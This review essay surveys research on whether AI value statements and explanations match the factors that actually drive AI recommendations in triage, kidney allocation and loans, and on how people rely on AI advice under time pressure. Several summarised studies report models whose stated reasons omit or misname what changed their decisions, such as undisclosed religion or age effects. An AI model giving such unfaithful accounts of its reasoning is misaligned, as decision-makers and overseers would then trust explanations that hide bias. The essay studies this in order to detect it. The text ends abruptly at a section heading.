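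A language model can write a fluent value statement for every recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to trust such explanations, because the model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about how it reached those answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model decided from whether the answer depends on reasoning the model wrote out first. A value statement written after the recommendation can't have caused it, but it could still correctly name the value behind it, which is what the decider needs.

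### Paired cases

The simplest test uses pairs of cases that differ only in a feature the stated value should ignore. Suppose a system is labelled "maximises expected lives saved". The testers ask it which of two invented patients, P and Q, should get the only bed.

| Test | P: age, added chance of survival | Q: age, added chance of survival | Choice that saves most lives | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
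| 1 | 50, 30% | 50, 25% | P | P |
| 2 | 30, 30% | 70, 25% | P | P |
| 3 | 70, 30% | 30, 25% | P | Q |
| 4 | 70, 40% | 30, 25% | P | Q |
| 5 | 70, 60% | 30, 25% | P | P |

The first three tests use the same forecasts, in which P gains more from the bed. The system picks P when both patients are 50 and when P is younger, but picks Q when P is 70 and Q is 30. Only the ages differ between these tests, so the label is false.

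Tests 4 and 5 show roughly how much the system favours the young. Suppose it multiplies each added chance by 1 + *wy*, where *y* is the number of years the patient has left (12 at age 70 and 50 at age 30) and *w* is the weight of one year. Choosing Q in test 4 means that

$$0.25(1 + 50w) > 0.40(1 + 12w), \quad \text{so } w > \tfrac{0.15}{7.7} \approx \tfrac{1}{51}$$

The same calculation for test 5 gives *w* < 0.35/5.3, or about 1/15. If the score has this form, a year of life therefore counts for between 1/51 and 1/15 of a life. Further tests with P's added chance between 40% and 60% would narrow the range.

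The testers still don't know whether the system gives priority to remaining years or to youth itself. To find out, they need a case where those two values lead to different choices. They could make both patients 50 and give P a heart condition that leaves him 12 years to live, while keeping his gain at 30% and Q's at 25%. If the system now picks Q, it is counting years, but if it picks P, it was probably responding to age.

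None of this works unless the testers can set the forecasts themselves. If they can edit only the age in a patient's record, the forecast will change too, because a 70-year-old often gains less from intensive care than a 30-year-old. A system that really counted only lives might then change its recommendation for a good reason.

Sex is easier to test, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues have tested it with real triage records. They used a second language model to rewrite 72,444 Bordeaux records so that only the patient's sex changed, then compared the scores. The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. In American data the difference was 2.2 points. When the researchers retrained the model on records without markers of sex, the gap disappeared. They stress that these effects are small and that the test can't show how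 nurses behave at the bedside. But it would show a hospital that wanted to install such a model how the model itself scores patients.

Young and Matthews found much larger effects in five general-purpose language models that had no special training in triage. They used 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, and the cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The share of pairs in which a model changed its urgency rating ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

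Testers need to check the direction of a model's changes as well as their rate, because a high rate doesn't by itself show a preference. Nemotron's changes went against women almost as often as against men, so they were mostly erratic. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as it did the man. Yet its ratings fitted later hospital admissions almost equally well for both sexes, so a hospital that only compared results by group could have missed the bias. Testers also need to measure how often the answer changes when they ask the same question twice. For Gemini-3-Flash, it changed in 0.4% of cases. Removing name, age and gender cut the model's rate of change from 11.7% to 0.5%, practically the same as when the question was just repeated.

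### Weights implied by many choices

A few pairs can show that a label is false, but testers need many choices to find out what the system values instead. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two patients at a time, using every pair from a set of eight. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (good, or skin cancer in remission). The researchers ran each model through all 28 pairs 30 times and compared its choices with those of 289 people.

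DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the younger patient regardless of drinking habits or health. Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B always preferred the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Saying that a DeepSeek model "weighs age, health and lifestyle" would have been false whenever the patients' ages differed. These models are no longer current, so the results are best treated as historical, but the method applies to any system that makes choices.

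Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, recovered weights for the four principles that medical ethics textbooks use: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two reasonable options each, and labelled each option as promoting a principle (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). The weights are those that best fit

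$$\log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers that favour the first option in case *i*, and *Δ<sub>i,v</sub>* is the first option's label for principle *v* minus the second option's. A large *w<sub>v</sub>* means that the decision-maker tends to choose the option that promotes *v*, even when it costs something else.

Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians answered once. Ten of the models had clearly unequal weights, and most fell within the physicians' range. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option.

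That consistency makes a model easier to test, but the weights are only as reliable as the labels. When eight other physicians labelled the cases again, any two of them agreed 59% of the time, though they mostly disagreed about whether a principle was involved. The principles are also too broad for a value statement. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 language models chose justice over the other three principles, but they mostly took justice to mean equal shares and less often need. In triage, a rule based on equal shares and a rule based on need can give the bed to different patients, so testers should recover weights for specific rules.

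### Stated values against revealed ones

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model gives when asked a general question with the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases.

Early comparisons found little agreement between the values models state and the values their choices imply. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how models ranked values when asked directly with the ranking implied by their choices, and found a negative correlation (−0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.32,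 compared with 0.41 for human participants. In both studies, the models' choices changed less than their statements when the researchers varied the questions, so a tester has more reason to trust the choices.

These results concern what a model values in general. A value statement is a narrower claim about one recommendation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing such a claim. Freedman and Toni gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients stick to them. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most. For each of three themes, Freedman and Toni fitted weights to 400 such problems, then used 100 new ones to check whether the attribute the model named was the one that contributed most according to those weights.

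They tested four small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning. The weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time.

The fitted weights could be wrong and the model's stated reason right, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute inferred from the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The stated reason therefore had some influence, but usually less than the one the model left out.

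Much of the disagreement came from close calls. When one attribute clearly dominated, the model named a different one in 11.0% of cases, compared with 42.0% when the top two were nearly level. This is a problem for triage, because people most need to know which value decided the recommendation when the call is close. The tasks were artificial and none involved choosing between patients, so these rates can't be applied to a hospital, but they are reason enough to check the value statements a model writes for its own recommendations.

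An explanation can also completely omit a factor that affected the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. A separate language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. It then writes versions of each application with and without each factor. If the decisions shift significantly, the software checks whether the reasoning cited the factor in the pairs where the decision changed.

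In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Either explanation would have seemed sensible to someone who read only that one.

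Models have shown similar gaps on medical questions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that a patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer to an exam question, but the model's explanations seldom mentioned it. Developers have since replaced the models the paper tested.

Stated and revealed values can also agree. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 19 configurations of 12 language models to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had damaged their own health, for instance by heavy drinking. The models held that patient responsible, much as people do. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time. These models mostly chose at random, and rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people).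 Their written reasoning usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. "I give both patients an equal chance" would have accurately stated the value behind their choices, whether or not a hospital wanted that value.

The label would not have been faithful everywhere. In the earlier kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues found that models almost never chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases used. The two patients in their own study were identical apart from the behaviour, so a model that disregarded it had no other basis for choosing between them. So a test on one kind of case can support a label that is false for another.

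### Rewording and repetition

Testers should also repeat each case in different words. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models' moral preferences changed when researchers presented a dilemma as a choice between several options instead of asking whether the model agreed with one of them. Freedman and Toni compared twelve runs of each problem, with the attributes and options in different orders. Any two runs produced the same choice 73% of the time and the same stated reason 62% of the time. If the reason changes more often than the choice, some of the reasons must be wrong or incomplete.

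This sensitivity is also an argument against the tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the usual methods don't suit language models' explanations, partly because small changes to the input can alter the answer for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. The objection is fair when a tester relies on a single pair, but it is weaker when the answers across thousands of pairs tend to shift in one direction, and by clearly more than they do from rewording alone.

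Asking for a reason can affect the decision. When Young and Matthews told five models to reason step by step, all five agreed less with the human triage scores, and four changed their ratings more often when the patient's gender changed. Testers therefore have to examine a system with its value statement switched on, as deciders will use it. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) suggests another check, naming the value behind each option in the question to see whether the model still chooses the same option.

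### What a test can establish in advance

Testing before deployment can show that a label is false, as test 3 did. When it finds no departures from the label, it can't prove the label true, but it can put a likely upper bound on how often they occur. If age never changes the recommendation in 300 randomly chosen pairs, it probably does so in fewer than 1% of pairs overall, since a system with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The result applies only to the version tested and, if the hospital can adjust the values, only to the setting tested.

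The test result also holds only for cases like those tested. Suppose a chemical leak at a school brings in forty children, but the testers used only adults. They could have included children, but they can't foresee every combination of injuries, shortages and missing records. An explicit formula has an advantage here because it will apply the same arithmetic to the children, even if the forecasts are poor. A learned model might follow a different pattern for the children while still showing the same label.

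Someone with thirty seconds to decide can't do this checking herself. She sees one recommendation about one group of patients, and in tests 1, 2 and 5 the biased system made the same choice an honest one would. To discover the bias, she would have to rerun the case with the ages changed, and repeat it often enough to rule out chance. Arcuschin and colleagues needed 2,500 loan applications to establish the effect of religion. Reading the system's explanation wouldn't help much, because it may sound just as reasonable when it is wrong. She can catch one kind of error, a choice that contradicts the figures on her screen. If the screen in test 3 showed that P would gain 30% and Q only 25%, she could see that a system claiming to save the most lives had picked the wrong patient.

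## What people do when shown consequences and values

A doctor can notice when a recommendation contradicts the figures on her screen, but experiments are needed to show whether people in her position use such information. Most existing experiments tested something close to a value statement, so interpreting the results requires knowing what participants saw.

A fire commander has to decide whether to send a crew into a burning building. Software could show her that going in may save the victim but injure the crew. It could name a value, such as "This plan puts the crew's safety first." Or it could advise her to keep the crew outside. If she sees only the consequences, she still has to decide how much each one matters. If the software names a value, she knows what it prioritizes and can disagree. If it only gives advice, she may change her mind without learning the consequences or the value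 behind it.

### Consequences in a burning building

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested the effect of showing consequences. Seventy-two people, mostly graduates aged 25 to 34, supervised a simulated firefighting robot that searched 14 offices for victims. A clock counted down to the building's collapse, and each task lasted at most 15 minutes.

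The team faced four kinds of decision: whether to search for victims or fight the fires, whether to evacuate someone with mild injuries before putting out a fire, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in for a critically injured victim. The robot made the decision or passed it to the participant, depending on how morally sensitive it predicted the decision to be. Participants could always take a decision back from the robot or hand one over.

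To model moral sensitivity, the researchers first asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam which facts mattered most in each kind of decision. Then 54 people rated the sensitivity of different versions of these situations and said what changes would alter their ratings. The researchers fitted a formula for each kind of decision to the resulting 1,153 data points. For the rescue of a critically injured victim, it was

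$$M = 6.47 - 0.050R - 1.91T - 0.48D$$

where *M* is the predicted sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6 and *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and both are otherwise 0. In a hot building with 50 minutes left and a victim far from the source, *M* is 6.47 − 2.50 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left, it rises to 5.47.

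The survey also suggested that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding once sensitivity passes about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues built two robots with thresholds on either side of that value. The less autonomous robot left every decision above 3.5 to the participant, while the more autonomous one left only those above 5.0. At a sensitivity of 3.97, for example, only the more autonomous robot would decide for itself.

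Everyone worked with both robots but saw only one type of explanation. Every explanation included the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered the sensitivity score. The last group also saw the potential good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written beforehand.

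People who saw consequences accepted fewer of the robots' choices about who should decide. Verhagen and colleagues ranked the 144 agreement rates (72 people with two robots each) from lowest to highest. The mean rank was 59.0 for the group shown consequences, 78.1 for the group shown feature contributions and 80.3 for the group shown no added information. The group shown consequences also took back more decisions from the robots.

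The type of explanation had a modest effect on what participants did, with an association of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The *p*-value is below 0.0001, but the reported statistics imply that the test treated about 1,900 allocations by 72 people as if they were independent. The comparison of agreement rates, with a *p*-value below 0.05, is a safer guide to how certain the result is.

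The timing of the interventions is more encouraging than their number. With the more autonomous robot, people who had seen consequences took back a larger share of decisions once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the share stayed roughly flat in the other two groups. Seeing the consequences seems to have made people intervene more when more was at stake.

### More intervention, but not clearly better decisions

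The explanations made no detectable difference to the share of victims rescued. Most participants rescued everybody and the lowest share was 82%, which left little room for a difference, so we can't tell from this experiment whether stepping in more often helps.

Verhagen and colleagues also used the 4.2 threshold to score whether participants took decisions back at the right moments. By that standard, participants intervened too little. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or above, they took it back only 27% of the time. But the threshold reflects how comfortable survey participants felt about a robot deciding, so it doesn't establish that a person would decide better. Taking a decision back also doesn't necessarily change the outcome, since a participant could still choose what the robot would have chosen.

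The extra involvement may have had a downside. The researchers scored each participant's control over the robot by its weakest part. One part was a questionnaire about time pressure, keeping an overview and feeling comfortable with one's decisions. The questionnaire was the weakest part in 24% of cases among people who saw consequences, compared with about 16% in each of the other groups. The explanations did not significantly affect the overall control score or people's trust in the robots.

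Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although one gave them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. This result was incidental, but it suggests that people are unlikely to work out a system's guiding value by watching it.

The display listed what could go well or badly under each option and left the weighing to the participant, without naming a guiding value. The experiment therefore supports telling the earthquake coordinator what she gives up by choosing site A, but it provides little evidence about whether the words "to save the most lives" would help her.

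In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), participants made pandemic triage decisions with advice, given without explanations, from a biased or an unbiased agent. They failed to compensate for the bias, and it carried over into the team's decisions. This is a reason to try explanations, but it doesn't show that they work, and participants in the other Dutch triage studies mostly ignored the explanations they got.

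### When the screen names a value

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of naming a value, though its tasks were writing tasks. In it, 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with an AI that suggested words. Some of them first saw a bar chart of the AI's values on social matters, trust, security and religion. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each.

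Seeing a chart of the AI's values reduced the AI-written share of the final text by an average of 20%. Participants in India relied on the AI more than Americans did, but the chart lowered reliance in both countries.

Two of the four groups differed only in whether they saw the chart, which is the kind of comparison a test of value statements needs. In one group, 40 people answered questions about their own values and then wrote. In the other, 34 people answered the same questions, saw the chart and then wrote.

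Another group saw the AI's values next to their own. Gao and colleagues expected this to have the strongest effect, since people could see exactly where they and the AI differed. But only the plain chart led people to write more distinctive texts, so giving people more detail about a disagreement doesn't necessarily make them act on it.

Gao and colleagues also found that most of the suggestions people received were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so participants can't have rejected many of them for expressing a value they disliked. More likely, the chart reminded participants that an AI can have a slant, and they became warier of all its suggestions.

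General wariness of AI suggestions is good if the goal is for people to write more in their own words. In triage, it could lead to deaths, because a doctor who follows fewer recommendations will reject sound ones along with bad ones. It also means that a false value statement might lower reliance as much as a faithful one.

Naming a value can instead draw people towards it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) studied this using decisions about donated kidneys. Participants answered 14 questions about who deserves a kidney, such as whether a record of violent crime should matter. Some then read what they believed was an AI model's assessment of their morality, for example that they cared more about a patient's number of dependants than life expectancy. The researchers had actually assigned these assessments at random.

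Everyone then chose one patient from each of 20 pairs. People who had read that they cared more about life expectancy tended to favour patients with higher life expectancy. The assessments had different effects when they appeared to come from human experts.

These statements described the participant and came without a recommendation, so they weren't value statements in the usual sense. But an adjustable triage system might show a medic a very similar summary of her own past choices. If that summary is wrong, she may not correct it and may instead start to decide as if it were true. Her later choices would then seem to confirm it.

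### Following a system that shares one's values

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues also used kidney allocation in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (2023). They randomly assigned online workers to judge ethical dilemmas with no AI recommendations, with recommendations from an AI whose values resembled their own, or with recommendations from one whose values did not.

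The two main results seem to conflict. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on people's decisions, but participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch if its values were similar to theirs.

A dissimilar AI can change more of a participant's decisions than a similar one, even if she is less likely to switch when it disagrees with her. Suppose each AI makes 100 recommendations. The similar AI disagrees with her 10 times, and she switches in 4 of those cases (40%). The dissimilar AI disagrees with her 50 times, and she switches in 10 of those cases (20%).

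A hospital would need to look at both figures. An AI that shares a doctor's values rarely disagrees with her but is persuasive when it does, whereas one with different values may change more of her decisions because it disagrees more often.

Participants responded to the values that the AI displayed through its recommendations. How similar they felt to the AI did not explain the effect. In a later dissertation, *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) writes that people relied more on an AI whose recommendations showed that it shared their values, but not on one that only claimed to share them.

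This counts against a label that reads "This system shares your values". It counts less clearly against "This ranking aims to save the most lives", because a doctor can check that aim against the figures. But participants could learn the AI's values over a series of dilemmas, whereas the doctor would have to learn them in training or trust the label.

People who defer more readily to a system that shares their values may still be thinking critically. If the system and the doctor both aim to save the most lives and still disagree, one of them has probably misjudged a patient's chances, and it might be the doctor. If the system has a different aim, she may learn nothing about the patients from its disagreement. A careful person would therefore pay more attention to disagreement from a system that shares her aim, at least if its forecasts are better than hers.

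The kidney results don't show whether participants scrutinise the AI's advice or just like being on the same side as it, because both would lead to the same behaviour. Researchers could test this by having the like-minded AI recommend a patient who is worse by every standard it shares with the participant. A participant who scrutinises the advice should reject that recommendation, so one who accepts it is probably just following the AI.

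Measures of trust can't settle this either. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found that people trusted agents more when they rated the agents' values as closer to their own. DARPA's medics similarly placed more trust in systems that decided as they would. That trust may rest on a shared bias, as with the medic who favours her own unit.

Park and colleagues found some evidence that people want more from an AI adviser than agreement. Their 121 participants read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that fit the participant's measured values and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

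When people chose whom they would ask about such a dilemma, they picked that last adviser most often, in 40% of choices, against 31% for the adviser that matched on both counts and 29% for the one that matched only on the decision. This may be because people like to hear a challenge in terms they accept. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so some may have wanted to prepare for the presentation all along and picked the adviser that agreed with them.

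The preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. People also declined to use any adviser in 12% of choices when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. People with more one-sided values opted out of consulting and drafting more often. The study recorded which adviser people chose, not what they did about the dilemma, so it can't show whether the advice improved anyone's decision.

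### Advice that comes with a reason

In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff compared moral advice from AI with advice from people. The first study used nine *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone must harm one person to save others. Participants received advice with an explanation. Deontological advice, which appeals to duties such as not harming an innocent person, made people more likely to follow it, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

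AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. A second study found the same for twenty everyday dilemmas, where both altruistic and egoistic advice changed people's choices. Telling people that the advice came from an AI therefore didn't protect them from its influence, and neither did giving them a reason. It is harder to say how much the reasons contributed, since that would require a group who received the same advice without reasons.

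The argument "this saves the most lives" may be much more persuasive in triage than in sacrificial dilemmas, where saving the most lives means harming someone who would otherwise be safe. A doctor allocating a bed doesn't have to overcome an aversion to such an act.

People seem to be poor judges of how much machines influence them. *ChatGPT statements can influence users' moral judgments*, a report on a study in *Scientific Reports*, notes that users may underestimate how much the chatbot's statements affect their answers to moral dilemmas. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, Everett's team found that people were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. Together with Wolff's results, this suggests that a doctor could sincerely say she distrusts a machine's moral advice and still be swayed by it. Asking people whether a value statement influenced their decision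 would therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

Advice may also change how responsible people feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators. According to a preprint of the study, the cadets had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers concluded that the "moral behavior" of an AI affected those decisions.

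The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. Yet an indirect measure of *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the one who causes an outcome, rose in the morally difficult situations. People can apparently feel that they are the ones acting while feeling less responsible for the result. Measuring both would be worthwhile in any trial of value statements, because supporters want deciders to take responsibility for the value, not only to feel that they are the ones acting.

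In the firefighting experiment, by contrast, people took on more decisions when they saw consequences. Several interviewees gave human control and responsibility as their reason. The two experiments differ in participants, tasks and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it gives designers some reason to show each option's consequences next to the recommendation, rather than rely on a recommendation with a moral justification.

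### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only whether people see a value statement when making an urgent decision about others. Gao and colleagues used the closest design, but they studied essays. In Verhagen and colleagues' study, the decisions were urgent, but people were shown consequences rather than a value statement.

A simple experiment would show the value statement to only one of two groups. A third group should see a neutral sentence of the same length, because any extra line takes time to read and may make people more careful. Researchers could also test all four combinations of showing or omitting the value statement and the consequences of each option, to find out whether the statement adds anything once people know the consequences.

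The recommendations need to differ in quality. Most should serve the hospital's value, but some should contradict the figures on the screen. Otherwise researchers can count how often people override the system but can't tell whether those overrides were right. The invented results below illustrate this.

| What happens | Sound recommendations overridden | Flawed recommendations overridden | Gap |
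|---|---|---|---|
| No value statement | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| The statement improves scrutiny | 12% | 40% | 28 points |
| The statement causes general distrust | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| The statement lends the system authority | 3% | 8% | 5 points |

The second and third rows would look equally successful in a study that reported only overrides of flawed recommendations, and the last row might look best in one that measured only overall reliance.

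Some recommendations should also be sound by the hospital's value but poor by another, such as choosing site A over site B. These have no agreed right answer, so researchers could first use concrete cases to ask participants how they would trade lives against life-years. They could then test whether the value statement brings participants' decisions closer to those answers or to the hospital's policy.

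Such an experiment would need more people than most of the experiments described here. If each person made one decision about a flawed recommendation, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overrides from 20% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 per group. Having each person make several decisions would reduce those numbers, but it would also give participants time to learn how the system behaves, and a doctor using it in a disaster for the first time wouldn't have that time.

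## What short deadlines do to moral judgement and reliance on AI

A doctor who has only seconds to judge a triage recommendation might respond differently from one who has an hour. Haste could change which value she favours, so that she rejects an aim she would have accepted on reflection. It could also leave her values unchanged but make her more willing to go along with the system. Psychologists have studied haste and moral judgement for years, mostly without AI. Research on haste and reliance on AI is newer, and most of it uses tasks that have a right answer.

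### Sacrificing one to save many

The idea that haste changes moral judgement comes largely from the psychologist Joshua Greene. On his *dual-process* account, people have a quick emotional reaction against harming someone, and they need slower, deliberate thought to override it when the harm would save more lives. People in a hurry should therefore be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. If the same applied to triage, a hurried doctor would be less likely to accept a ranking that aims to save the most lives.

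*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) tested whether a short deadline changes moral judgement in 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read ten dilemmas, such as whether to throw someone out of an overloaded lifeboat, and said whether the act was morally right. One group had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes. When the dilemma involved using force on a victim as the means of saving others, the hurried students accepted the sacrifice in 48% of cases, compared with 69% for the students who waited. The deadline made no significant difference in the remaining dilemmas. The result was similar when the researchers told another 80 students either to answer quickly and intuitively (50%) or to take as long as they liked (68%).

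A much larger experiment did not find the effect. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Hurried people accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of cases and those who waited in 45.3%, a difference that chance could explain. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. By Greene's account, haste should matter most in this dilemma and make people less likely to approve of pushing him. Instead, haste raised approval, from 15% among those who had to wait to 25% among hurried people.

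The time limits in these two experiments are closer than they look. Suter and Hertwig's eight-second limit began after the students had read the dilemma, which took them 27 or 28 seconds on average. Tinghög and colleagues' 35-second limit apparently had to cover the reading too. The experiments differ more in how long the unhurried groups had to wait.

In Japan, haste also did the opposite of what Greene's account predicts. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) report in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* that 119 female students accepted the sacrifice 52.9% of the time when they answered intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion.

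Even when haste makes people refuse, the reason may not be moral. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, point out that people may say "no" to a hard question when they are short of time. In a sacrificial dilemma, "no" means both refusing to harm someone and doing nothing, so researchers can't tell a principled answer from an easy one. On a triage screen, the easy answer would probably be to accept the recommendation, so taking it could look like obedience to the AI.

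Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers had set time limits or delays, distracted people with a second task, tired them out beforehand, or encouraged them to think hard or go with their gut. The pooled effect was in the direction Greene predicted but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of unhurried people accept a sacrifice, an effect of that size means about 47% of hurried people do. None of the four methods had a significant effect on its own. Small studies with contrary results seem to be missing from the published literature, and when Rehren corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.02.

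Greene's own early test had already given the theory only partial support. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the test, in which people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The researchers predicted that this distraction would make people slower to accept a sacrifice, less likely to accept one, or both. According to Tinghög and colleagues, it made people about three-quarters of a second slower to accept a sacrifice, but no less likely to accept one.

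Researchers have now fairly well established that a short deadline has no large, general effect on whether people approve of sacrificing one person for many. A small effect is still possible, as is a larger one in certain kinds of dilemma, because the results Rehren pooled varied far more than chance would explain. Rehren also included only studies that asked people what is right, leaving out those that asked what they would do, which is closer to a doctor's position. Still, these results give a hospital little reason to expect its staff to hold different values when they have ten seconds to decide instead of ten minutes.

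### Following advice against the clock

Deadlines seem to have a clearer effect on how people treat advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens after seeing each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, a second-best one half a point and a wrong one nothing. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% on its own. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

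In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers, including one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien but didn't cut anyone off. The table shows the average results. "Over-reliance" is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
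|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

People who saw the advice first copied bad answers much more often with the timer than without it. The increase was smaller for people who had to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice.

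Still, relying on the AI was a reasonable response to the timer. Hurried people without AI scored 15 points lower than unhurried ones, while those who saw the advice first scored only three points lower. They checked less and worked almost twice as fast, but their scores fell little because the AI was usually right and its mistakes were random. By contrast, a system with the wrong guiding value errs in the same direction every time two values conflict, so a habit of not checking could do far more harm.

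The habit also seems fairly stable in each person, since people who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues looked more closely at hurried participants who received a random mix of the three kinds of help. On hard puzzles, the more reliant half scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The less reliant half did about as well either way, and were faster when the advice came first.

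The other experiment gave a weaker result. 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. One likely reason is that people who had worked against the clock kept working the same way once it was gone, so they still hurried in the untimed blocks. If hospital staff are similar, drills that always use a countdown might teach them to skip checks even when they have time for them.

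*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments with shorter deadlines. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations, but over-reliance can't explain the whole effect of time pressure, because people without the aid had trouble too.

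In a study by Tatasciore and Loft, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to assign to a mission, a decision somewhat like sending out a rescue team. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds.

### Conflicting results

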